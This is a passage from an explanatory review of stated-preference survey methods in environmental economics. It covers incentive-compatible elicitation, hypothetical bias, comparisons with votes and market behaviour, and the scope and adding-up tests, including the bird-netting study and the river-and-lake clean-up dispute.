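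The researchers randomly assigned about half of the respondents to choice-matching and told them that three more names would be drawn. For each, the researchers would divide 1,000 zloty, this time according to the average forest donation of people who had named similar amounts for the solar panels. Suppose a respondent wants to keep 800 zloty and give 200 to the forest. If she exaggerates her WTP for the panels to look generous, the researchers may group her with people who gave the forest an average of 900, and she would keep only 100.

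After removing the three fastest respondents from each group, Zawojska and Krawczyk had 195 people. Their answers, in zloty per year, were:

| | Ordinary survey | Choice-matching |
|---|---|---|
| Mean WTP | 198 | 300 |
| Median WTP | 100 | 120 |
| Middle half of answers | 20 to 200 | 60 to 400 |
| Number of people who answered zero | 11 | 5 |

The two distributions differed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). In a statistical model that allowed for the zeros, the estimated average difference was 84 zloty (95% confidence interval about 1 to 168).

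Zawojska and Krawczyk argue that the higher values may be more truthful. In theory, respondents have several reasons to understate their WTP when an open-ended question does not explain how the agency will use the answers, and choice-matching produced fewer zeros. They also cite a 2018 study by Vossler and Holladay, who made an open-ended question incentive compatible in a different way and also got higher values. But the same theory implies that some respondents have a reason to overstate, so a higher average does not by itself show that answers are more truthful.

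In the choice-matching group, WTP for solar panels was also only weakly correlated with forest donations (0.19). Someone who gave 900 zloty to the forest but cared little about solar panels could do best by claiming to care a lot, so that the researchers would group her with other generous people. Donations averaged about two-thirds of the 1,000 zloty, so this incentive could have raised the stated values.

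Respondents' expectations about the correlation matter more than the correlation itself. Zawojska and Krawczyk later asked 166 other people from the same panel to guess it. Only about half expected forest donors to offer more for solar panels, and more than a quarter expected them to offer less. Anyone in the main survey who expected them to offer less had a reason to misreport.

Choice-matching also required longer instructions, which may have made people think harder about the programme. Zawojska and Krawczyk point out that the two groups rated the programme as equally important, but people can think harder about something without finding it more important. They suggest a better test, in which researchers tell participants what the good is worth to them and see whether choice-matching brings their answers closer to that amount.

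### Responsibility for the outcome

Comerford and Lades (2021), in *Responsibility utility and the difference between preference and desirance*, object to the assumption that a truthful vote measures how much a policy would benefit the voter. People may feel proud or guilty about what they choose, and Comerford and Lades call the value of these feelings "responsibility utility". It disappears when someone else decides. A polite guest may take the smaller of two slices of cake and still wish the host had handed her the larger one. Comerford and Lades use "desirance" for a person's ranking of outcomes that she has no part in choosing.

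Suppose the wetland programme would leave a respondent $20 better off after tax, but she would pay $30 to avoid the guilt of having voted to tax her poorer neighbours, so she truthfully votes no. If the government went ahead without asking her, she would gain $20, so her vote is a poor guide to the policy's effect on her. Feeling responsible can also raise stated values, for example if voting for conservation makes people proud. But if she would be unhappy about her neighbours' tax bills whoever imposed them, researchers should count that unhappiness, because the policy itself would cause it.

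These feelings may strongly influence survey answers because the material incentive to tell the truth is so small. If a respondent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of changing the outcome, a programme that would leave her $30 better off gives her an expected gain of only 0.03 cents from voting yes. Even slight pride or guilt about the vote itself could outweigh that.

Comerford and Lades propose asking people how satisfied they would be with outcomes they cannot influence. They accept that the answers may suffer from hypothetical bias, but think measuring the right thing may be worth it. Zawojska and Krawczyk reply that choice-matching could avoid this trade-off, since it rewards truthful answers without making anyone responsible for a policy. They add that this would work best if the real-money question affected only the respondent. Their own real-money question in Warsaw did not meet that condition,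 because people chose between keeping money and planting a forest, which could itself make them feel proud or guilty.

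## Survey answers compared with payments, votes and market behaviour

Theory can show which questions reward a truthful answer, but not how people answer them. To find out, economists compare survey answers with real payments, binding votes and estimates based on market behaviour. People usually say they would pay more than they do when the money is real, though the typical gap is smaller than the best-known averages suggest. Survey results have come fairly close to vote results in the few direct comparisons. Surveys also tend to give slightly lower values than estimates based on market behaviour.

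### Real payments

In a typical test, a researcher asks one group what they would pay for something and asks another group the same question with real money at stake. The ratio of the average hypothetical value to the average real one is above 1 if people overstate what they would pay. Tests have used goods such as strawberries and an electric juicer, as well as donations for wildlife.

Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, collected 83 of these ratios from 28 studies. The median was only 1.35, but a few very large ratios, including one of 25, raised the mean to 2.60. If respondents say the wetland programme is worth $80 to them, dividing by the median to correct for overstatement gives $59, while dividing by the mean gives $31.

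List and Gallet's earlier meta-analysis, from 2001, put the average overstatement at a factor of about three. Foster and Burrows published a larger one in 2017, and Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, kept 131 studies after reviewing more than 500 articles. Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2019), in *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, set the earlier results side by side and added their own, from 462 ratios with a median of 1.41 and a mean of 2.11. The meta-analyses disagree about which studies show the most bias:

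| Meta-analysis | Studies | Comparisons | Private goods, compared with public goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet (2001) | 29 | 58 | Less bias |
| Murphy and colleagues (2005) | 28 | 83 | Less bias, but only in some models |
| Foster and Burrows (2017) | 78 | 432 | More bias |
| Penn and Hu (2018) | 131 | 908 | Less bias |
| Atozou and colleagues (2019) | 87 | 462 | No significant difference overall |

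The disagreement comes partly from what each team counted as a fair comparison. Murphy and colleagues found 59 studies that reported both hypothetical and real values, but kept only those that measured willingness to pay in money and used the same question format for both. List and Gallet were less strict and included a study by Brookshire and Coursey that compared open-ended survey answers with bids in a real auction, so its ratios mixed hypothetical bias with the effect of changing the format. Two of its ratios, for willingness to accept, were at least 17 times the average of the others. Murphy and colleagues showed that List and Gallet's finding of more bias in willingness-to-accept questions was sensitive to those two ratios.

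Penn and Hu (2021), in *The Extent of Hypothetical Bias in Willingness to Accept*, found that most willingness-to-accept (WTA) studies showed either no hypothetical bias or less than willingness-to-pay (WTP) studies usually do. In their own experiment with a container of honey, hypothetical and real WTA did not differ significantly. Fear of exaggerated answers is therefore a weaker reason to avoid WTA questions than many researchers have assumed.

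The averages also depend on how many surveys used a technique meant to reduce the bias. In Atozou and colleagues' data, about a third of the ratios came from such surveys. The median of those ratios was 1.08, compared with 1.58 for the rest. A meta-analysis that includes more recent studies may therefore find less bias even if people's answers to plain hypothetical questions have not changed.

Murphy and colleagues found that the ratio rose with the amount people stated. Their model predicts almost no bias at a stated value of $10, a ratio of 1.5 at $21.50 and a ratio of 2 at $32.50. Some of this pattern may be a statistical artefact, because a study whose hypothetical average is too high by chance will have both a large stated value and a large ratio. The researchers put little weight on individual explanations because they had no theory of which characteristics of a study should matter.

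### Why a donation is an imperfect benchmark

About half of the studies Atozou and colleagues collected are about private goods, whose value economists could learn from sales. For public goods, researchers cannot tax participants, so the real payment is usually a donation. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021) report in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* that environmental tests of choice experiments rely almost entirely on donations, mostly out of money the researchers have just given the participants.

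Free riding inflates the ratio of stated WTP to donations. If people's average WTP for the wetland programme is $60, but they say $80 in a survey and donate $30, the measured ratio is 2.7, although they overstated their WTP by a factor of only 1.3.

A real donation can also overstate how much someone values a cause. Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter found significant hypothetical bias when people chose contributions to a wildlife campaign, but none when they chose vouchers for themselves. They argued that people like to see themselves as generous, which inflates hypothetical answers about good causes and may inflate real gifts too. Nobody knows how far these two errors offset each other, so the ratio of hypothetical to real donations is a poor correction factor for a survey about a tax.

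In choice experiments, researchers can compare either the value of a whole programme or the values of its attributes with real behaviour. Haghani and colleagues reviewed 57 articles that compared hypothetical choices with more realistic ones. Slightly more than half found clear bias, and the rest found negligible bias or mixed results. Many found that people in hypothetical choices agreed to buy or support something too often, and so overstated its total value, but traded off its attributes much as they did with real money. If that held in the wetland experiment, the $30 for another 100 hectares would be more believable than the $115 for the whole of Programme A.

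### Attempts to remove the bias

Cummings and Taylor proposed the best-known remedy, *cheap talk*, in 1999. Before the valuation question, the researcher tells respondents that people tend to overstate what they would pay, explains why this might happen, and asks them to answer as if they had to pay. In a *certainty follow-up*, the researcher instead asks respondents after they answer how sure they are, for example on a scale from 1 to 10, and may count an unsure yes as a no.

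Both remedies lower stated values on average. In Atozou and colleagues' model, cheap talk multiplies the ratio of hypothetical to real willingness to pay by about 0.75, and certainty correction multiplies it by about 0.53. A ratio of 2 would fall to about 1.5 with cheap talk and about 1.05 with certainty correction.

The average includes many failures. The second part of *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, by Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, reviews 56 tests of remedies. In one, by Moser and others, cheap talk reduced the bias in most of the values people placed on attributes of apples, but most of these reductions were not statistically significant. In another, by Silva and others, it worked only on participants who found the task easy. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, suggest that some scripts appeared to fail because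 there was little bias to remove. They also found that cheap talk worked better for public goods and when the survey reminded people of their budgets or of substitutes. But Atozou and colleagues, who pooled all the remedies, found them more effective for private goods.

Certainty correction can make stated and real payments match, but the researcher has to choose how certain respondents must be for their yes votes to count. Suppose that 45% of respondents vote for the wetland programme at $80. If a third of those yes voters rate their certainty below 8, counting their votes as no reduces support to 30%. With a cut-off of 6, support might fall only to 40%. Champ and others found that hypothetical donations matched real ones when they counted only very certain respondents, but there are no real payments for the wetland to guide the choice of cut-off. Penn and Hu (2023), in *Adjusting and Calibrating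 Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, found strong evidence that the method can remove the bias completely or overcorrect it.

Adjusting for uncertainty is less straightforward in choice experiments. Haghani and colleagues cite a study by Dekker and others in which it *raised* WTP for flood protection. Uncertain respondents had chosen the opt-out more often, so their doubts had not made them say yes too easily. Bobinac found that irrelevant information could also shift people's certainty scores.

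Researchers have also asked respondents to swear an oath to answer honestly. In a hypothetical referendum run by Jacquemet and others, people who signed an oath were less likely to vote for the public good. But in three of the four choice experiments that Haghani and colleagues found, an oath left willingness to pay unchanged. None of the four compared answers with real payments, so we can't tell whether the oath failed or the answers were already honest.

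Scripts that stress the survey's influence on policy seem to convince more people of that influence, but the effect on their answers is unpredictable. In a German study of renewable energy by Oehlmann and Meyerhoff, such a script had no significant effect on WTP. Zawojska and others asked about two beliefs separately and found that WTP for renewable energy was higher among people who expected their answers to affect policy and lower among those who expected to have to pay. A script that strengthened both beliefs could therefore move the average either way.

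Giving people more time has sometimes had a larger effect. In health surveys, letting respondents think overnight cut stated willingness to pay by up to about 40%. But extra time made answers less accurate when Tilley and others asked people in Africa what payment they would accept to take part in a hygiene programme. Those with time to think gave lower figures, and actual participation showed that even the quick answers had been too low.

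About half of the 56 tests had no realistic benchmark, and the researchers generally treated a fall in willingness to pay as a success. That assumes the original answers were too high. If they were accurate or too low, a script that warns people against exaggerating would make the survey less accurate.

### A town votes on a property tax

Binding votes on taxes avoid the free riding that distorts donations. Robert Johnston's *Is hypothetical bias universal?* (2006) compared survey responses with one such vote, a public referendum. Vossler and colleagues count it among several studies in which single yes/no votes gave valid answers when the survey had consequences.

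*Understanding the consequences of consequentiality* (Vossler and Watson, 2013) reports a similar test in which most respondents did not know that a real vote was coming. In November 2010, the town of Middleborough, Massachusetts, voted on a property-tax increase to pay for open space, recreation and the protection of its water supply. Voters had rejected a similar proposal in 2002, and this time supporters kept quiet to avoid stirring up opposition. The researchers sent their first 1,250 surveys before any media coverage, and only 6% of those who responded said they knew about the referendum.

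The survey asked for a vote on the same programme and, separately, how far respondents thought officials would take the results into account. The researchers analysed only people who went on to vote in the election. Vossler and Watson, in slides titled *The role of consequentiality in the external validation of stated preference methods*, give these results:

| | Number of votes | Share voting yes |
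|---|---|---|
| Referendum | 8,166 | 53.5% |
| Survey, all respondents | 478 | 50.7% |
| Survey, people who thought it might have some influence | 370 | 57.4% |
| Survey, people who thought it would have none | 91 | 25.6% |

The survey under-predicted support, whereas most payment experiments would suggest over-prediction. The shortfall was small for the town as a whole, but between 9 and 11 percentage points in three of the six precincts. When the researchers excluded people who thought the survey would have no influence, the prediction for each of those precincts came within about 2 points of the real result.

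But in the other three precincts, dropping the disbelievers made the predictions worse. In one, the survey had been 1 point too high, and the error grew to 9 points. For the whole town, the survey went from 3 points too low to 4 points too high. None of the errors in the restricted sample was statistically significant, so the result is consistent with believers voting as they had said they would, but it does not show that a survey predicts a town's vote better without the disbelievers.

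The effect on stated values was large. Average WTP was about $22 a year for the whole sample and between $26 and $28 for believers, depending on the model. For disbelievers the estimate was −$9, with a standard error of nearly $9. Adding a cheap-talk script to this survey would probably have made the under-prediction worse.

### Trees in Quebec

Vossler and colleagues' experiment in Quebec shows more directly how answers change when the consequences become real. They recruited 220 adults, mostly through Laval University's mailing lists, and asked each to vote on 12 projects to plant trees along streams or roads on farmland. The projects differed in length, number of rows and location, and would cost each participant between C$10 and C$75. The researchers randomly assigned people to four versions of the experiment:

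- In one binding version, a die chose one of the 12 projects, and the group then had to pay for it with a probability equal to its share of yes votes.
- In another, every yes vote put a coloured poker chip for that project in a bag and every no vote put in a black one. A single draw decided the outcome.
- In a third, people knew that their votes would decide which project, if any, they had to pay for, but not how.
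- In the advisory version, nobody had to pay, and the researchers said only that they would share the results with a government agency.

Participants in the binding versions received C$100 at the start, which they could keep even if they left. Three projects won, so the participants in those sessions paid and the trees were planted.

WTP did not differ significantly between the three binding versions, but it was 32% to 43% higher in the advisory version, depending on the project. For a 600-metre roadside planting with three rows of trees, estimated WTP was C$46 in the version with dice and C$60 in the advisory one. These ratios are close to the median in the meta-analyses. Everyone in the session had to pay if a project won, so neither figure comes from an ordinary donation appeal.

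Of the 55 advisory respondents, 25 saw at most a weak chance of influencing policy. Without them, the gap between the advisory and binding estimates was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.18), but the advisory estimate for the same planting was still C$54.50, 18% above the binding one. With only 30 advisory respondents left, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of that size.

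### Keeping only the people who believe

People who believe that officials will read a survey may differ in other ways from people who doubt it, so dropping the doubters may change the kind of people in the sample as well as the quality of the answers. For example, a Middleborough resident who distrusts the government may doubt that officials will read the survey and also oppose any new tax. She would then vote no in both the survey and the referendum, and excluding people like her would make the programme look more popular than it is.

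The actual yes vote in Middleborough was 53.5%. If disbelievers were as common among all voters as in the survey, and believers voted as they had told the researchers, then roughly 38% of disbelievers must have voted yes, compared with 26% in the survey. On these assumptions, disbelievers understated their support for the programme in the survey, but they did support it less than believers. Vossler and Watson tested for self-selection with a two-equation model and found no significant correlation between the unobserved influences in the two equations, though a sample with 91 disbelievers could miss a moderate one.

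The Quebec experiment offers a better check, because Vossler and colleagues also asked people in the binding versions how much influence they thought they had on policy. If people who doubted their influence simply had different tastes, their WTP should have differed from that of the others even when they had to pay. It did not differ significantly in any of the three binding versions, but there was weak evidence of a difference in the advisory version (p = 0.08). This suggests that doubt about the survey's influence affected the answers, though each version had fewer than 60 participants.

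The two studies also used different cut-offs. The Middleborough study excluded only people who saw no influence at all. In Quebec, only one advisory respondent gave that answer. Excluding the six who saw at most a very weak influence made little difference, and the gap stopped being statistically significant only after the researchers raised the cut-off further. A researcher who can choose the cut-off after seeing the answers has some freedom to choose the result.

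Excluding respondents who thought their answers didn't matter raised estimated WTP in Middleborough and lowered it in Quebec. That fits the theory of consequentiality, which makes no prediction about such respondents, but it also means that researchers can't correct for disbelief by adding or subtracting a standard amount. The remote wetland may be an especially hard case, since most of the respondents live far away. *Examining the perceptions and effects of survey consequentiality across population subgroups* (Morgan, Huth and Hindsley, 2018) compared resident and non-resident users of artificial reefs and reported better construct validity for residents.

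### Comparisons with market behaviour

Carson, Flores, Martin and Wright made the largest comparison between surveys and market behaviour in *Contingent Valuation and Revealed Preference Methodologies* (1996). They collected 616 pairs of estimates from 83 studies. Each pair had one estimate from contingent valuation and one from behaviour, such as trips or house prices, for much the same good. On average, the survey value was 0.89 times the behavioural one, and the median ratio was 0.75. When they gave every study equal weight, the average ratio was 0.92.

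These ratios, which seem to contradict the payment experiments, use a different benchmark. Travel-cost and hedonic values come from models, and Murphy and colleagues point out that such estimates contain a lot of unexplained variation. They therefore treat the comparison as a test of convergent validity, whereas comparisons with real payments test criterion validity. (They describe the 0.89 as a correlation, but it is the average ratio.)

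Behavioural estimates can depend heavily on modelling assumptions, such as the value of travel time. Suppose an angler's trip to the wetland takes six hours and $60 of fuel. The trip costs $120 if an economist values the time at $10 an hour, and $240 at $30 an hour. If time and fuel both rise in proportion to distance, doubling the cost of every trip also doubles the estimated value of the site. A survey estimate that was 1.2 times the behavioural estimate would then be only 0.6 times the new one, without any change in what anglers said or did.

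Later checks have mostly looked at choice experiments. In the 1990s, Adamowicz and others found that surveys and actual recreation choices could give similar results once the analysis allowed for different amounts of randomness in each. If real choices are noisier, all the weights in a logit model shrink by the same proportion. The weight on area might fall from 0.6 to 0.3 and the weight on cost from −0.02 to −0.01, but WTP, which depends on their ratio, would still be $30 per 100 hectares. Agreement on such ratios does not guarantee good forecasts. Haghani and colleagues describe a beach-access study by Whitehead and others in which the survey gave reliable estimates of visitors' gains but a biased estimate of how many trips they would take.

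In transport, surveys can produce values that are too low. Chiu and Guevara found that an ordinary choice experiment gave a lower value for commuters' time than their real choices did. The difference disappeared when the questions were based on a trip the respondent had actually made. Questions about a wetland can't be based on experience in this way if the respondent has never seen it.

Very few of these checks use behaviour that people did not know was being observed. Haghani and colleagues found only seven such comparisons for choice experiments, all in transport and consumer research. A ratio near 1 for fishing trips is also better evidence about surveys of anglers than about surveys of taxpayers who will never see the wetland.

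### When the average is right but the difference is wrong

Economists often use surveys to measure differences as well as averages. A government might want to know whether people are willing to pay more to protect the wetland when they learn that a rare bird nests there. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, shows that the usual tests for hypothetical bias cannot establish whether a survey measures such differences accurately.

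Suppose that researchers tell half of the participants about the bird, and that average WTP comes out as follows:

| | Not told about the bird | Told about the bird | Average of both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real payment | $40 | $60 | $50 |
| Hypothetical payment | $50 | $50 | $50 |

The information raises real WTP by $20 and does not change hypothetical WTP, but a standard test would find no hypothetical bias because the overall averages are identical. If the hypothetical answers were instead $70 and $90, they would be $30 too high on average but would still give the correct difference of $20.

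To write this in general terms, let S be 1 when the payment is hypothetical and 0 when it is real, and let D be 1 for people who receive the information and 0 for everyone else. Then:

WTP = a + δS + τD + γ(S × D) + ε

The information raises WTP by τ when payments are real and by τ + γ when they are hypothetical, so γ is the bias in the effect. A test that only compares the overall averages cannot isolate γ, because it measures δ + γ/2 when half of each group receives the information. In the example, δ is $10 and γ is −$20, so the test gives zero.

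Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments that varied both the stakes and another treatment, and found that the two kinds of bias sometimes had opposite signs. He concludes that experimenters who want to measure treatment effects should keep paying for real choices, at least with some probability. He accepts that the traditional comparison measures the right thing for a survey that aims only to estimate average WTP.

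The distinction matters for scope tests, which compare stated values for different amounts of a good, and for choice experiments, which estimate what people would pay for a little more of each attribute. Many studies find that hypothetical bias affects the total value and not the values of individual attributes, but the Quebec experiment is an exception. Respondents in the advisory version would pay C$6.30 for every extra 100 metres of trees, compared with C$3.90 in the binding version with dice.

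## Whether stated values rise with the amount of the good

Researchers cannot compare what people say they would pay for the remote wetland with real payments, but they can use a scope test to check whether people say they would pay more to protect a larger area of it. If respondents gave the same $80 for 50 hectares as for 5,000, it would be hard to believe they were valuing wetland at all. This failure to respond to the amount, known as scope insensitivity, is central to the case against contingent valuation. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, says the critics' main claim is that respondents are inherently unresponsive to the characteristics of the good.

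### The bird study

The best-known case of stated values failing to rise with the amount of the good comes from research that Exxon funded after its tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska in 1989. One of the researchers had read in a newspaper that more birds died in waste-oil ponds in the central United States than in the spill. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) used these ponds to test whether people would pay more to save more birds.

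In May and June 1991, 1,205 shoppers recruited at two malls near Atlanta filled in a questionnaire. It described a regulation that would make owners cover the ponds with wire netting, and asked the most their household would agree to pay each year in higher prices. Each shopper was randomly assigned one of three versions, which differed only in how many birds the nets would save.

| Birds saved each year | Share of the 8.5 million birds on the migration route, as described | Mean WTP | Median WTP | Answers analysed |
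|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | "much less than 1 percent" | $80 | $25 | 288 |
| 20,000 | "less than 1 percent" | $78 | $25 | 286 |
| 200,000 | "about 2 percent" | $88 | $25 | 281 |

Desvousges later recalled that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test. The $8 difference between the smallest and largest programmes has a standard error of about $15, so the true difference could be as much as $37. Even then, people would be paying less than 50% more to save a hundred times as many birds.

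A common objection is that someone who cares about the survival of the population, and not about each bird, might regard all three shares in the second column as negligible. The researchers included the shares because people in earlier focus groups had often worked out percentages for themselves. The objection may explain why the answers were so similar, but not why people offered an average of about $80 to prevent a negligible loss.

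Some shoppers may also have estimated what the programme would cost rather than what it was worth to them. Many pretest participants did this, so Desvousges and colleagues added a sentence to the questionnaire to discourage it. The answers of any shoppers who still did so would not have depended on the number of birds, because putting nets over the same ponds costs the same however many birds are saved.

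A second experiment, with 1,607 other shoppers, attracted much less attention. Some valued local centres that would limit the damage from oil spills of less than 50,000 gallons. Others valued the same centres plus regional ones for larger spills. WTP was no higher for the full programme, whether the question was open-ended or yes/no, so the open-ended format cannot be the whole explanation. But the researchers had removed the word "small" from the description of the spills under 50,000 gallons, because pretest participants thought it made them sound unimportant. People who didn't know how little 50,000 gallons is may not have realised how much the smaller programme left out.

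### Embedding and its rival explanations

Kahneman and Knetsch's 1992 warm-glow argument rested partly on a related pattern. They asked separate groups of Vancouver residents about environmental services in general, about disaster preparation (one part of those services), and about rescue equipment and staff (one part of the preparation). The average amounts the groups said they would pay were similar. But people who had first valued the broader services then stated much lower amounts for the rescue equipment than people asked about it alone. Kahneman and Knetsch called this embedding, because the value of a good seemed to depend on the larger good in which the survey placed it.

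Defenders of contingent valuation criticised the questionnaire and the design, and Desvousges and colleagues also thought it was hard to tell how the goods related to each other. For example, someone may not think of rescue equipment as an environmental service.

At least five explanations could account for such results, and they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Why people pay little more for more | What it predicts |
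|---|---|---|
| Satiation | Each extra bird matters less than the one before | Values rise quickly at first and then level off |
| Substitution and limited income | Protecting one wetland makes a second less necessary and leaves less money to pay for it | A wetland is worth less when others come first |
| Vague scenarios | People imagine the missing details or doubt that the larger programme would work | Clearer descriptions make values rise with the amount |
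| Warm glow | People pay for the satisfaction of supporting a good cause | People pay about the same for any amount, and pay again for each new request |
| Symbolic response | People picture a single oil-soaked bird and express how they feel about it | Values are flat when people see one amount, but may rise when they see several |

Satiation and substitution are compatible with accurate answers, but satiation can explain the bird study only if people cared a lot about the first 2,000 birds and hardly at all about the next 198,000. Limited income is also a weak explanation unless people set aside a small fixed sum for good causes, since $80 is a tiny part of most household budgets.

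If warm glow is the explanation, respondents may be willing to pay the amounts they state, but for any good cause rather than for the birds in particular. A symbolic response may not reflect willingness to pay at all.

### Separate samples or the same people

The bird study was an external scope test, in which each respondent sees only one amount. In an internal test, the same respondent values several amounts. Choice experiments usually include an internal test, because the cards show programmes of different sizes.

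Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers on the bird study, argued in a foreword to its 2010 edition that external tests demand more of people than markets do. A shopper can compare a small jar of honey with a large one, but the Atlanta shoppers had nothing to compare 2,000 birds with. A failed external test therefore may not mean that people don't care about the amount. But people also have nothing to compare with when a government surveys them about a single programme, so their answers may be just as insensitive to the amount.

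Internal tests are easier to pass. Someone who has offered $80 to protect 300 hectares may offer more for 500 just to be consistent, even if the $80 was a guess. Passing therefore shows that she recognises the larger programme as better, but not that either dollar figure is accurate.

### Counting passes and failures

Reviewers disagree widely about how many studies pass scope tests. Carson found 22 studies that tested for scope, of which four failed and two had mixed results. In 2012 Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train reviewed a larger literature and concluded that a little more than a third of studies passed. Chung (2025), in *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?*, cites a 2017 review by Burrows and others in which 27 of 59 studies of passive-use values failed external tests, including 7 of 11 on forests.

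Such totals depend partly on how much researchers disclose. Whitehead's *They doth protest too much, methinks* (2024) describes how the 2012 review classified two of his papers. In one, he and his co-authors reported both the statistical models that showed a scope effect and those that did not, so the reviewers counted it as mixed. Whitehead's team tried to do the same in the other, but a referee called the extra results "nonsense" and the editor agreed. The published version contained only one model, which passed, so the reviewers counted the paper as a pass. His complaint is fair, but it also implies that some other published passes might look less convincing if readers could see every model.

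Whether a study passes a scope test also depends on its sample size. A study with few respondents can easily miss a real scope effect, while a very large one can pass even if people would pay only a dollar more for a programme ten times the size. The number of passes is therefore weak evidence of whether stated values rise by a reasonable amount.

### How large a rise is plausible

After the bird study, the panel led by Arrow and Solow required surveys for damage claims to show "adequate" responsiveness to scope. The panel's members later said that "plausible" would have been a better word. Whitehead recommends judging plausibility by the scope elasticity, which compares the percentage change in WTP with the percentage change in the amount:

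scope elasticity = (change in WTP ÷ average WTP) ÷ (change in amount ÷ average amount)

For 2,000 and 200,000 birds, this gives an elasticity of ($8 ÷ $84) ÷ (198,000 ÷ 101,000), or about 0.05. Chung reports that other environmental studies have found elasticities between 0.15 and 0.88. If the elasticity were 0.2 at every quantity, saving a hundred times as many birds would be worth about 2.5 times as much.

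Some of the critics treat 0.20 as the lowest plausible elasticity, but Whitehead questions this cut-off. Economic theory doesn't supply one, because people who want almost no more of a good could have an elasticity close to zero. So although the bird study's elasticity is unusually low, that alone cannot prove that the answers were wrong.

### The adding-up test

In the early 1990s, Hausman and other critics proposed a test that avoids having to decide how large a rise is plausible. Suppose the government could protect a northern marsh, a southern marsh or both. A respondent would pay $50 for either marsh alone, but once the northern one is safe she would pay only another $30 for the southern one. She should then be willing to pay $80 for both. Using v for well-being and y for income, as before:

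v(neither, y) = v(north, y − 50) = v(both, y − 50 − 30)

The first and last terms show that paying $80 for both marshes would leave her exactly as well off as having neither. The $30 already reflects any satiation or substitution, so neither can explain a failure. Adding the two separate values of $50 would be a mistake, because the second $50 is what she would pay if the northern marsh were still unprotected.

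A survey can pass a scope test and still fail an adding-up test, which requires the values of the parts to sum to the value of the whole. Suppose a government divides a clean-up into four equal parts. A respondent will pay $40 to support any programme that helps the environment, plus $5 for each part it includes. She would pay $60 for the whole clean-up and $45 for a single part, so her answers pass the scope test. But if a researcher asks separate groups of people like her to value each part in turn, the four values add up to $180, three times the $60 for the whole.

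Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2015), in *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality*, found that the values people gave to the parts of a clean-up added up to about three times the value given to the whole. They had earlier criticised a survey by Chapman and others, which valued a larger and a smaller clean-up, because they thought the difference between the two values was too small. Chapman and others replied that their critics had misinterpreted the scope test. For the 2015 study, Desvousges and colleagues adapted the same survey and divided the clean-up into four increments, each valued on the assumption that the earlier ones were already in place. They concluded that either the answers were untruthful or people's preferences did not fit standard economic theory.

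McFadden and Train reprinted the study in their 2017 book *Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods*. The oil company BP, which faced damage claims after the *Deepwater Horizon* spill of 2010, funded every chapter but one. Whitehead, who became the study's most persistent critic, had worked on Florida's assessment of damage from the same spill. Both sides had a stake in the outcome, so their arguments deserve close reading.

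### The dispute over rivers and lakes

*Shots fired at the end of a debate on contingent valuation* (2025), an economist's blog post, quotes both sides of a 2020 exchange in the journal *Ecological Economics*. Whitehead argued that the survey did not follow the theory of the test and that, given its design, we should expect the values of the parts to add up to more than the value of the whole. One reason is that people who value a later part have not paid for the earlier ones, so they have more money left.

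In standard theory, this effect is tiny. The person in the earlier example earns $40,000 and would pay $79.84 for an improvement that raises her index of environmental quality from 1 to 1.002. If a second improvement raises it to 1.004, she would pay $159.36 for both together. If she values the second as though she had received the first for free, her two values add up to $159.52, only 16 cents more. The effect could triple the total only if income mattered far more than it does in this example.

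Whitehead also objected to the quality of the data. Support did not fall steadily as the cost rose, and between 15% and 45% of respondents, depending on the part of the clean-up, still said yes at the highest cost. The critics replied that his own data were no better. Of 15 data sets in his papers, 12 had at least one place where support rose with cost, and between 14% and 53% of respondents said yes at the highest cost. Parsons and Myers (2016), in *Fat tails and truncated bids in contingent valuation*, found that in about 60% of 86 published studies, at least 20% of respondents accepted the highest cost in at least one version of the survey.

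The reply works against anyone who rejects this study but accepts the rest of the literature, but it doesn't improve the data. High support at the top cost could explain much of the failure. Suppose the highest cost is $400, and 15% of respondents say yes at any price because they approve of clean water. They add at least $60 to the estimated value of every programme. Adding the values of four parts counts that $60 four times, while valuing the whole counts it once.

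The third disagreement was about statistics. Desvousges and colleagues had used only the Turnbull lower bound. Whitehead, in *A replication of willingness-to-pay estimates in "An adding up test"*, tried three other estimates, and in two of them found no significant difference between the whole and the sum of the parts. The critics replied with a list of twelve alleged mistakes, and they were right about at least two.

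First, he had added up medians, which cannot show whether the values themselves add up. Suppose three people value one part at $0, $10 and $100, and another part at $100, $10 and $0. Each part has a median value of $10, so the medians sum to $20, but the three people's totals are $100, $20 and $100, with a median of $100.

Second, Whitehead had treated overlapping confidence intervals as evidence that two values did not differ, although intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant. He later called this an "embarrassing mistake". He then recalculated the interval for the whole clean-up with a method suited to imprecise data and got $234 to $2,062. The sum of the parts, $1,114, fell within that range, so he maintained that the study had not shown a failure.

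That conclusion is technically correct, but it provides little support for contingent valuation. The range is so wide that the whole could be worth anywhere from a fifth of the sum of the parts to nearly twice that sum. Whitehead has a better argument against relying on the Turnbull estimator alone. The lower bound it gives may be much further below the true mean for the whole than for the parts, so a threefold gap between the bounds doesn't establish a threefold gap between the means. The study casts serious doubt on whether the values add up, but its data are too noisy to settle the question.

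Bishop and Boyle considered the adding-up test more generally in *On Adding-Up as a Validity Criterion for Stated-Preference Studies* (2021). A clear failure would show that at least some of the answers are not the true WTP of people with standard preferences. But Boyle's earlier point about markets applies here too, because if people's purchases failed the same test, the fault might be in the standard theory as much as in the survey. A failure also doesn't show whether the values for the parts are too high or the value for the whole is too low.

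A government can avoid part of the problem without resolving the dispute. If it plans to clean up all the rivers and lakes, it can ask people to value the whole programme instead of adding up values from separate surveys. Their answers may still include goodwill, but the government will not count the same goodwill several times.

### Attempts to make answers more sensitive

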